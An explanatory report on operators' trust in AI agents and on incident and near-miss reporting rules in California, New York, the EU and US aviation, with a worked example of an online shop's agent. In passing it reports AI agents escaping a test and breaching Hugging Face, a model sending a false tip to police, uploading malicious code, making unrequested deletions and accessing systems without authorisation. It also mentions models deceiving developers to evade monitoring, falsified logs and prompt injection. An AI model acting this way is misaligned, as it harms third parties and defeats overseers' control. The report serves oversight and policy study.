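Surveys by the programming website Stack Overflow suggest that use can grow while trust falls. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code in 2025, down from 43% in 2024, while the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) changed the answer options, so the large recovery in trust it reports may partly reflect the new wording. It found that 87% had some trust in AI output,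 including 48% who trust it when they can easily verify it and 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. Only 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

Most developers sound well calibrated, because they say they trust what they can easily verify, which is partly trust in their own checking. Some of their behaviour is consistent with this. Only 20% of those who develop with AI use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). But Wu and colleagues found that programmers who work on safety-critical systems approved most types of action without close review more often than other programmers did.

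### "That was the old model"

Telling users that an AI has been updated can restore their trust quickly. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 80% of the time, then 20%, then 80% again. Before it improved, some participants read an apology, a denial, a promise or a notice that the model had been updated, and others read nothing. After the update notice, trust ended about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than with no message, and higher than it had been at the start. A return to the starting level would have been reasonable if a new model had replaced the faulty one, but a rise above it is harder to justify because the AI was no more accurate than at the start. The AI improved in every group, so we can't tell how people would have reacted to an update that fixed nothing.

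People tend to assume that updates help. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent that moved around a simple grid, then decided whether to adopt an updated version. They were biased towards seeing improvement, even though the researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. They judged best when they saw both versions side by side in a situation where the two behaved most differently. At the online shop, the engineer could run the old and new agents on the same past changes and read the changes on which the agents disagree.

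Updates can improve or worsen a language model's performance. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive releases of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness and found that scores moved by eight percentage points on average. It recommends testing each new release instead of relying on old scores.

An update that reduces errors can still increase harm, because users have learned where the old version was reliable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) calls for updates that stay compatible with this knowledge. Suppose the shop's agent makes 50 database changes and 50 display changes a month, and its ten errors are all in the database changes. The engineer reads only the database changes and catches every error. If a new version makes only five errors, all in the display changes, an engineer who still reads only the database changes will miss all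 five.

"That was the old model" is a good reason to restore trust to the extent that the fault was in the part that changed. The engineer can test this by giving the new version the task that went wrong, several times and in different wording. But a new model does not improve the barrier, which here is the engineer's own review. If the engineer missed the bad change before the quiet weekend, they may miss the next one too, whichever model writes it.

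An engineer who discounts the old version's errors must also discount its successes. Suppose the old version got 8 of 100 changes wrong. Dismissing the 8 errors but still counting the 92 successes would give an error rate of zero. A fairer method is to count every old result as, say, a quarter of a new one, which turns Beta(8,92) into Beta(2,23). The estimate stays at 8%, but new results change it more. Twenty correct changes in a row would lower it to 4.4%, compared with 6.7% if the old record counted in full.

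If people always accept the reply that an error came from an old model, no incident will ever count against the system. Silent errors are the easiest to dismiss this way. If a company replaces its model every three months, any error that takes longer than that to find will belong to an old model by the time it is reported. This would apply to most of Anthropic's 2026 incidents with long detection delays. One remedy is to keep a separate record of the company's fixes. If a company has announced four times that an update stops unrequested deletions, and the deletions came back three times, an engineer should put the chance that the next fix works at about 33%.

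It is unclear how much operators reset their reliance when a new model arrives. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) reports that Reddit users discussed new releases as changes in reliability and trust. But jc-aiwiki reports that the longest runs of Anthropic's coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no sudden increase when new models came out. This suggests that some heavy users extend their reliance gradually, though the figure covers only the longest 0.1% of runs.

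### A missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that compares near-misses with visible failures in people's work with AI agents. One could use the online shop. Programmers would supervise an agent in a simulated shop, and after a run of good changes the agent would send foreign orders to the wrong table. The researchers would randomly assign each programmer one of four endings:

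1. An automatic test blocks the change.
2. The test misses it, but no foreign order arrives before a routine update overwrites it.
3. The test misses it, and the shop stores wrong amounts until an audit finds them 20 tasks later.
4. The test misses it, and the shop goes offline at once, losing as much money as in the third ending.

An automatic test has to catch the error, because if the programmers caught it themselves, the careful ones would end up in the first group. Everyone should eventually read the same description of the error, so that the groups differ only in its outcome and when they learned of it. A fifth group should see no error, since programmers may check less as a session goes on even without one.

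Afterwards, the researchers would ask separately about trust in the agent and confidence in the test, and record how many changes the programmers opened. They would also plant a new error to check whether the programmers read the changes they opened. By the benchmark used earlier, trust in the agent should fall equally in all four groups once they know of the error. Confidence in the test should rise after the catch and fall after the other endings. If programmers checked less after the lucky escape than after the outage, that would show outcome bias in their behaviour as well as their opinions.

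If each person sees one planted error, the experiment would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 10% and 20% of errors. The five groups would total about 1,000 people, roughly as many as Anthropic hired for its test. A larger version could tell half of each group that a new model had replaced the old one, but actually replace it for only some of those people.

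## What must AI developers and deployers report today?

Until someone runs such an experiment, most evidence about near-misses with AI agents will have to come from workplace incidents, which companies can usually keep private. As of December 2026, California and the EU require AI developers to report certain serious incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws cover very few near-misses, and their reporting deadlines start only once someone has found the error.

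Nobody would have to report any of the four endings at the online shop to a regulator. The rejected change and the quiet weekend harmed nobody, and the wrong amounts and the outage only cost the shop some money. Operators base their trust in a system largely on errors of this size, which are too small for the laws to cover.

### California: 15 days from discovery

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

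1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

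A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone suffers harm. The deception does not have to succeed, so the rule could cover a caught error as well as a lucky escape. But the law mentions only deception of the developer. That leaves out an agent that openly breaks through a permission limit, because it deceives no one, and an agent that falsifies its log to mislead the engineer at the online shop, because the engineer is a customer.

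A separate rule gives developers 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A near-miss that doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident is not covered. If an agent tried to switch off a hospital's ventilators and a nurse stopped it in time, the developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

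For a silent error, California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, however late that is. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and another nine days to tell them. The tip injured nobody, so it would not have qualified for reporting. If it had, only the nine days would have counted towards the deadline, and Anthropic would have met it.

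The law puts some indirect pressure on developers to detect incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents. A company that promised weekly searches and skipped them could therefore face a penalty of up to $1 million, even if it promptly reported whatever it later found. Failing to report an incident carries the same maximum penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

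### New York: 72 hours from a reasonable belief

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The main difference is the act's 72-hour reporting deadline. Reports go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. IRMI, a US publisher on risk and insurance, lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that the act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

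The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

This wording could matter for errors that somebody notices but does not understand, such as the unauthorised communication that an OpenAI team saw in late May 2026 but did not escalate. If such an incident qualified, lawyers in New York would argue about whether the team had seen enough to form a reasonable belief, while those in California would argue about when the company "discovered" the incident, a word that SB 53 does not define.

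### The EU: two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

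The definition includes harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", so it still applies when a person working with the system fails to catch its error. An example is a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis, leading to serious harm to the patient.

Because the EU definition of a serious incident includes violations of fundamental rights, it also covers silent errors that injure nobody. For example, if a recruitment system unlawfully marked down women for six months before auditors discovered it, this could be a serious incident in the EU but would not be a critical safety incident in California. The EU definition excludes near-misses because the harm must have happened.

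The first set of duties covers high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The provider (the company that supplies the system) must report disrupted infrastructure to a national authority within two days, a death within ten days and other serious incidents within 15 days. The EU has moved to postpone most of its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

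The second set has applied since August 2025 to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including the large language models behind many agents. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Many leading developers have agreed to follow a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for these reports. It uses the same two-, ten- and 15-day deadlines and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

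The breach rule covers some events that many people would call near-misses. If an agent breaks into another company's servers and leaves without taking anything, the break-in itself may be reportable.

The table compares the four sets of rules. The last two columns assume that the error did enough harm to meet the definition.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Near-miss | Silent error found late | Visible failure |
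|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developer to California's emergency office | Only if the model deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developer to New York's financial regulator | As in California | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Within 72 hours |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to a national authority | No | 2 to 15 days after the provider becomes aware | 2 to 15 days |
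| AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Developer to the AI Office | Only if it involved a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's role | 2 to 15 days |

Most countries have less than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

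### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

Whether the breach of Hugging Face had to be reported depended on the definition of a reportable incident. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

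The wording of SB 53 suggests why. The first and third kinds of incident require death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software company is unlikely to cause either. The second includes cyberattacks by models, but presumably only when the harm reaches the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth is harder to rule out because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. But an escape does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer, and it would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because its act defines incidents the same way.

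The code's rule on cybersecurity breaches probably explains the EU notification, since OpenAI has signed the code. But companies can also notify regulators voluntarily, so the notification does not prove that EU law required it. The AI Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, and how it applies to a model still in testing is less clear. SB 53 is more explicit on this point, since its reporting form must include a question on whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model.

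GovAI adds that EU rules do not require incidents to be independently investigated or developers to routinely share what they learn with each other. It also notes that the public heard about the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the companies they had breached and government evaluators, so mandatory reports evidently played little part.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, considers its failure to cover the hack a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but by late August it was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draw up new safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies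 to develop new AI safety plans*). His order can't change the definition in the statute, however.

### What US agencies ask for without a law

The federal government has asked for much more than the states require. Hoefer reports that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October 2026, the White House task force told developers to report any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage quickly. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this. Companies told to report at once have to guess what counts as an incident, and whether "at once" means after the error, after its discovery or after an investigation ends.

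The guidance NIST, NSA and CISA published that month is more precise about what counts, but it is voluntary. Its three reporting practices are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer says it also gives developers channels for reporting near-misses as well as incidents to the three agencies. The Hugging Face breach would very probably qualify as a control incident, because the agents overstepped their operator's controls without instruction. The visa applications would very probably qualify too, although neither case seems to have met California's definition.

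The guidance and the task force's demand cover different events. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page to trick an agent into leaking data, the guidance does not treat the leak as a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent. The task force would still expect to hear about it. Neither seems meant for ordinary mistakes such as the online shop's wrong amounts.

The guidance also recommends, but does not require, that organisations decide in advance how they will recognise near-misses and score their severity. This could limit outcome bias, because staff would have criteria before they knew how an event had ended.

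NIST's slides from a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish a formal report to a government body about a qualifying incident from the continual exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and others. For now, most near-misses can be shared only through this exchange, and companies have reasons to withhold information even there. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of when engineers knew, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

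Before 2026, what companies published voluntarily could also focus on other people's wrongdoing. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on an Anthropic framework for reporting serious incidents, although the company regularly published detailed reports on people who had misused its models. Operators can learn about misuse from such reports, but very little about how often a model makes mistakes for honest users.

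### What deployers must report

A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its work, such as the online shop. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only frontier developers to report, so a deployer that has not trained a frontier model has no reporting duty under either law. It may still report as a member of the public. The state offices must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

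This leaves a gap for silent errors, because the deployer is often the first to find them. An audit at the shop would uncover the wrong amounts, but the agent's developer might never hear of them. The EU addresses this for high-risk systems by requiring deployers that identify a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Deployers have no such duty for near-misses.

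A separate, planned federal rule would require US companies that run critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). It is not specific to AI. A power company would report a break-in by an AI agent as an attack, but probably would not have to report a silent error by its own scheduling agent.

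People working on AI incident management have not yet settled what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises the May workshop of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying these responsibilities as work still to do. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI.)

### What companies tell their investors

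Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must also tell investors about important risks, whether they develop AI or deploy it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) tested how well these companies' SEC filings match what goes wrong. Of 9,001 recorded AI incidents, 2,230 involved at least one SEC-registered company, and the paper analysed 1,901 of those. For each one, it checked whether a company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether one did so afterwards.

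The study sorted risks into seven broad domains. In 42% of cases, companies had not disclosed a risk in the relevant domain either before or after the incident. Even if any mention of harm from AI counted as a match, 26% of cases would still have had no matching disclosure.

Companies did not necessarily report the other 58%, because the study matched types of risk, not individual events. A general warning that AI might leak personal data would count for a later leak, even if no filing ever mentioned that leak. Two coders checked 94 incidents whose risk type companies had disclosed both before and after the incident, and agreed in 89 cases that the filing described the harm that occurred. This supports the matching, but a filing can describe a harm without reporting the incident that caused it. The study also counted a risk as disclosed if any company involved had disclosed it, so a developer's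 general warning could count even if the deployer had disclosed nothing.

An investor may need only the type of risk, but an operator will learn almost nothing from these filings about how often a system fails or whether anyone caught the errors.

### What operators hear

Operators learn even less from mandatory reports, because both states keep them confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year from 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028. Such a summary could show that deception by models had become more common, but an operator could not use it to judge a particular system.

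SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report dangers or violations. The company must tell these employees about their rights, but it doesn't have to tell them about incidents. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel, send the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures and responses with officers and directors every quarter. An engineer has no right to those updates if they supervise the same model every day but have no such risk duties and did not raise the concern. Gluck notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules.

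The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing operators' trust. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and stay aware of automation bias. Providers that find a system breaks the rules must correct it and, where applicable, inform deployers. But deployers do not have to tell the employees who check the system's output about near-misses.

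The engineer at the online shop, which has no high-risk system, has even less information. If the same agent had deleted another shop's tables last month, the engineer would find out only if the developer, the other shop or a journalist published it.

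## Which reporting practices does the evidence support?

Like the engineer at the online shop, airline pilots once knew little about near-misses outside their own company. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misread the instructions for approaching an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, according to NASA (2021), but had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

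The United States responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Its history is a useful guide to how near-miss reporting might work for AI, as are the records of hospitals and of companies testing self-driving cars.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began collecting reports itself in April 1975, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* says the FAA recognised that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting the programme. Since April 1976, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has received the reports, while the FAA pays for the system and limits the penalties. The system works in five steps.

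1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report of an incident they were involved in or saw.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may contact the reporter for details. Between them they have over 175,000 hours of flying experience, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.
3. NASA removes the names of people and companies, along with anything else that could identify them. It sends the part of the form with the reporter's name back as proof of filing.
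4. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it. It also publishes lessons in a newsletter, *Callback*, and adds reports to a public database.
5. If the FAA learns from another source that the reporter broke a rule, it can still record the violation but waives the penalty.

According to Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the waiver covers only inadvertent violations and excludes accidents and criminal offences. The reporter must also have filed within ten days and have had no recorded violation in the previous five years. The FAA may not ask NASA who sent a report, and NASA may not disclose the reporter's identity to the FAA.

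ASRS introduced all these protections together, so we can't tell from its success which of them matters most. Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law there made air traffic controllers' reports confidential, protected the controllers from punishment and made reporting compulsory. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Compulsion must explain part of the rise, but compulsion alone rarely gets people to report mistakes that nobody else has noticed.

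### What the number of reports can show

By September 2017, NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, about one alert for every 234 reports. In 2023, it expected more than 100,000 reports and about 243 alerts, both 52% more than in 2020, according to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023).

AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called the rise a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". It may have been, but airlines flew far less in 2020 because of the pandemic, so reports would probably have risen anyway.

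The number of reports depends on the number of incidents and the share that people report. If aviation incidents fall from 1,000 to 800 while the share reported rises from 10% to 20%, reports rise from 100 to 160. A regulator who looked only at reports would think flying had become more dangerous. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on how common such reports are.

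Incident counts are more useful when someone has estimated what share of incidents is reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Better reporting could raise that count by at most a tenth, so any larger rise would mean that collisions had increased. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI near-misses.

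A single report can reveal a hazard nobody knew about, and a large number of reports is some evidence that workers trust the reporting system enough to use it.

### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

In a 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found higher rates of detected errors in the units whose nurses thought most highly of their managers, although she had expected well-led teams to make fewer mistakes. A researcher who did not know the error rates then interviewed the staff. Staff in units with high rates tended to discuss mistakes openly, while those in some units with low rates feared punishment. Edmondson concluded that the better-led teams were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more.

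Eight units are too few to settle the question, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had really made. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a low count as proof of safety. A unit that makes 30 errors and reports 20% of them will report 6, so it will look much safer than a unit that makes 20 and reports 80%, or 16.

Staff also fail to report events for reasons other than fear. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general compared harm to hospital patients with the hospitals' own incident reports and found that the reports covered only 14% of the harm. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not thought of the event as something to report. Staff also lose interest in reporting if nothing seems to come of it. In a 2006 survey of Australian hospitals by Evans and colleagues, the barrier to reporting that doctors and nurses cited most often was lack of feedback.

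### California's disengagement reports

California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their "disengagements" every year, meaning occasions when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Many of these were errors that the driver caught.

Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported 18,050 miles and Waymo, Google's sister company, reported 13,219. Baidu's figure came from only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo's came from 110 in 1.45 million. With so few events, Baidu's long-run figure could plausibly have been between about 8,300 and 49,000 miles, so readers could learn almost nothing from the ranking about which cars were better.

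The companies also drove on different roads and decided for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company could improve its figure by testing on empty roads, or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. In 2020, Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt criticised using disengagements as a measure of safety.

The same could happen to near-miss reports about AI. If customers choose the agent with the fewest reported near-misses, developers will have a reason to look less hard for them.

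### Near-misses as well as harm

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, shows that US reporting rules for nuclear power, aviation and some kinds of biological research all cover near-misses or other warning signs. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Near-misses are much more common than disasters, so they can reveal weak safeguards sooner. However, the airline research described earlier suggests that companies learn mainly from the kinds of near-miss they already recognise as dangerous.

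The obvious problem is volume. Suppose an agent makes a million changes a day for thousands of companies, gets 1% wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. They would catch 9,000 errors a day, matching a year of ASRS reports in under two weeks. ASRS has struggled to keep up with its own reports. According to an old InvestigateWest account, about ten part-time experts read every report within three days, but the staff fully processed only 20% of them.

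Developers could count routine catches automatically and write up only the more informative events, such as errors that got past the last barrier, errors of a new kind, and errors that could have done severe harm. The 1,000 errors a day that reviewers miss in this example would still be too many to describe individually, so developers could also write one report per fault and include the number of changes it affected.

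Ortega instead proposes that a developer write a structured argument, before releasing a model to the public, that the model doesn't threaten national security. The developer would then report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. The same rule would suit smaller risks. If a developer claims that its agent can't delete a table without approval, one unapproved deletion disproves the claim, even if the table was empty.

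Neither filter is perfect, because small harms can matter when added together, as Sidhu and colleagues note, and a fault that looks trivial at one shop may be affecting thousands. The automatic counts therefore need to cover all known errors, including those without a written report.

### Was it a barrier or luck?

No experiment has tested whether labelling each near-miss as either a caught error or a lucky escape improves operators' decisions. The case for doing so is inferred from two findings described earlier, that people tend to treat lucky escapes as successes and that a count that combines the two can fall while harm rises.

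Naming the barrier that worked and the ones that failed first would make it harder for a company to describe every lucky escape as a catch. The police website's spam filter apparently stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. These details let readers see that Anthropic's own controls had a gap and that someone else's filter prevented the harm. Anthropic described this and its other October cases as having had "minimal real-world impact", a phrase that would fit equally well if its own monitoring had stopped the tip.

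A barrier can also work too late to prevent all the harm. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a model uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems removed the code after about an hour, but by then 15 computers had downloaded and run it. Describing this incident only as a caught error or only as a failure would be incomplete.

### Describing what almost happened

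Experiments on hazards such as hurricanes support this practice more directly. People took more precautions when a description made the possible harm vivid than when it made a near-miss look harmless. For the false tip, the equivalent would be to write that detectives could have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist. Writing "The tip was not investigated" would be equally true but could make readers less cautious.

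A vivid description could also lead people to trust a good system less than it deserves. Suppose an agent gets 2% of changes wrong and the people it replaced got 4% wrong. If a frightening notice persuades a company to return to doing the work by hand, the company's error rate will double. One safeguard is to describe only the next step that would have caused harm and how likely it was, rather than the worst possible outcome. It would also help to compare the agent's error rate with that of the alternative.

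There is some evidence that being candid about faults need not reduce trust. In the driving simulator at Ulm, warning drivers about a possible malfunction did not measurably lower their initial trust. It is unknown whether operators' trust in an AI agent would also hold up after they read a description of a near-miss. A fall in trust is sometimes warranted, since operators who relied on the agent too much ought to rely on it less.

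### Errors and uses

To calculate an error rate, an operator needs the total number of runs as well as the number of errors. Developers can publish both, as Anthropic did in its July notice, which reported six test runs with unauthorised access among 141,006 reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

This rate is hard to apply elsewhere because it covers many kinds of test, and the review later turned out to have missed some of them. A company can also lower its reported rate without improving anything. If an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 difficult tasks, its error rate is 1%. If it then completes 90,000 easy tasks with no errors, its overall rate falls to 0.1%, even though it is no better at the difficult ones.

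Companies can prevent this by giving separate figures for each type of task and saying how many outputs somebody checked. If they consider exact usage figures a trade secret, a range such as "between 5,000 and 10,000 uses" would still be far more informative than no figure.

### Three dates instead of one

Hoefer argues that reports should give separate dates for when an incident happened, when the company detected it and when it told others. Without all three, readers can mistake slow detection for slow disclosure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), for example, says the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, though Anthropic didn't know about it for most of that time.

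A company can also make its response look fast by choosing when to start timing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors used a flaw to reach Anthropic models they were not supposed to use. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors' route in had been open for several weeks. An operator who read only the 90-minute figure would think Anthropic's monitoring was excellent.

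Companies often don't know exactly when an error began, and staff may see signs of it long before anyone understands them. Companies can state this uncertainty in their reports, and Sidhu and colleagues point to a proposal to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. They also note that the EU's draft template has a field for an end date but doesn't define it, so one company might give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. The template would be clearer if it had separate fields for those two dates and for the date of the first sign of trouble.

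### Which model was it?

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip. An engineer whose own agent runs on Haiku 4.5 can use that information, but would find "one of our models" nearly useless.

Naming the version in a notice makes it easier for a company to blame an old model, and operators may accept that explanation too quickly. But without the version, operators couldn't test whether a newer one repeats the error. The notice can name the version and also report what happened when the developer gave the current version the same task.

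Unreleased models are harder to identify in incident reports. In its July notice, Anthropic named two models and called the third an "internal research test model". If a company later releases a version of such a model, customers can connect it to the incident only if the company gives the model a permanent label and publishes the connection on release. Nobody has tested whether version numbers help operators, so this norm is inferred from evidence that error rates change between versions.

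### Sending the findings back

ASRS was meant to return information to the people at risk through alerts, the newsletter and the public database. An archived version of NASA's *Program Briefing* says alerts go to people who can correct the problem. For AI, those people would include the engineer at the online shop, who can check the agent's changes more closely today even if the developer needs a month to fix the fault.

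The Australian survey supports feedback as a way to keep people reporting. The experiment with a persuasive AI assistant, described earlier, supports it as a way to improve calibration, because students relied less on the faulty assistant only when they learned that it had been wrong. But those students heard about their own assistant's errors within minutes, so the experiment is weaker evidence that engineers will change what they do after reading about somebody else's agent.

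Publishing details may help attackers, and the organisations affected may object, as they did before Anthropic's October disclosures. But operators can usually decide what to check from the type of task, the model version and the barrier that failed. They don't need to know which website had a weakness or how to exploit it.

### Protecting people who report

Candid reports can become evidence in court, so companies and their lawyers have reason to keep them vague. ASRS addresses a similar fear through a rule that the FAA will not use a qualifying report, or information derived from it, to discipline anyone (NASA, 2021).

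Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for different designs. A regulator that relies on voluntary reports will receive fewer of them if it fines the people who send them. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, which is roughly how US aviation works. NASA collects reports to learn from them, while the FAA enforces the rules and another agency investigates accidents.

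The evidence from aviation is about protecting individuals. A comparable measure for AI developers would protect an engineer who reports having approved something without reading it, and perhaps the engineer's team. Protecting the company would go further. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests "safe harbors", legal rules that shield companies from liability arising from their reports. It also suggests having developers pay a deposit, which they would get back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith.

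Critics can reasonably worry that a company would use a safe harbour to escape responsibility for harm it caused. Based on the ASRS rules, the protection could cover only inadvertent errors reported promptly, exclude serious harm, and apply to the report but not to evidence from other sources. A customer who lost money could then still sue and use the shop's records as evidence.

Anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects airlines, because so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one was involved. Anonymity also seems to conflict with naming the model version. The ASRS database offers a partial solution, since it leaves out the names of pilots and airlines but usually includes the type of aircraft. An AI report could likewise name the model without identifying the people who used it.

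### A notice rewritten

Suppose the developer of the online shop's agent discovers that the foreign-currency error has occurred at many shops. It could write a reassuring notice like this invented one:

> We recently found that our shop agent had applied incorrect currency settings for a small number of customers. We corrected the settings within 90 minutes. The impact was minimal, and we have since released an even more capable version of the agent.

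Every sentence could be true. The following version describes the same invented event according to the norms above.

> Between 6 March and 20 April, version 4.1 of our shop agent wrote 6,200 changes to currency settings. In 31 of them, it sent foreign orders to the wrong table. Reviewers at the shops rejected 19 of these changes. The other 12 went live, each at a different shop. Three shops stored wrong amounts for a total of 214 orders. The other nine avoided this only by luck, because no foreign order arrived before a routine update overwrote the change. A customer's audit found the error on 4 May, and we corrected the settings within 90 minutes. We told the affected shops on 6 May and are publishing this notice on 11 May. We have searched all 6,200 changes for this error but not for others. Version 4.2 replaced version 4.1 on 20 April and made the same error twice in 200 new changes of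 the same kind. We recommend that shops keep reviewing its changes to currency settings, and that shops that used version 4.1 check the foreign orders they have taken since 6 March.

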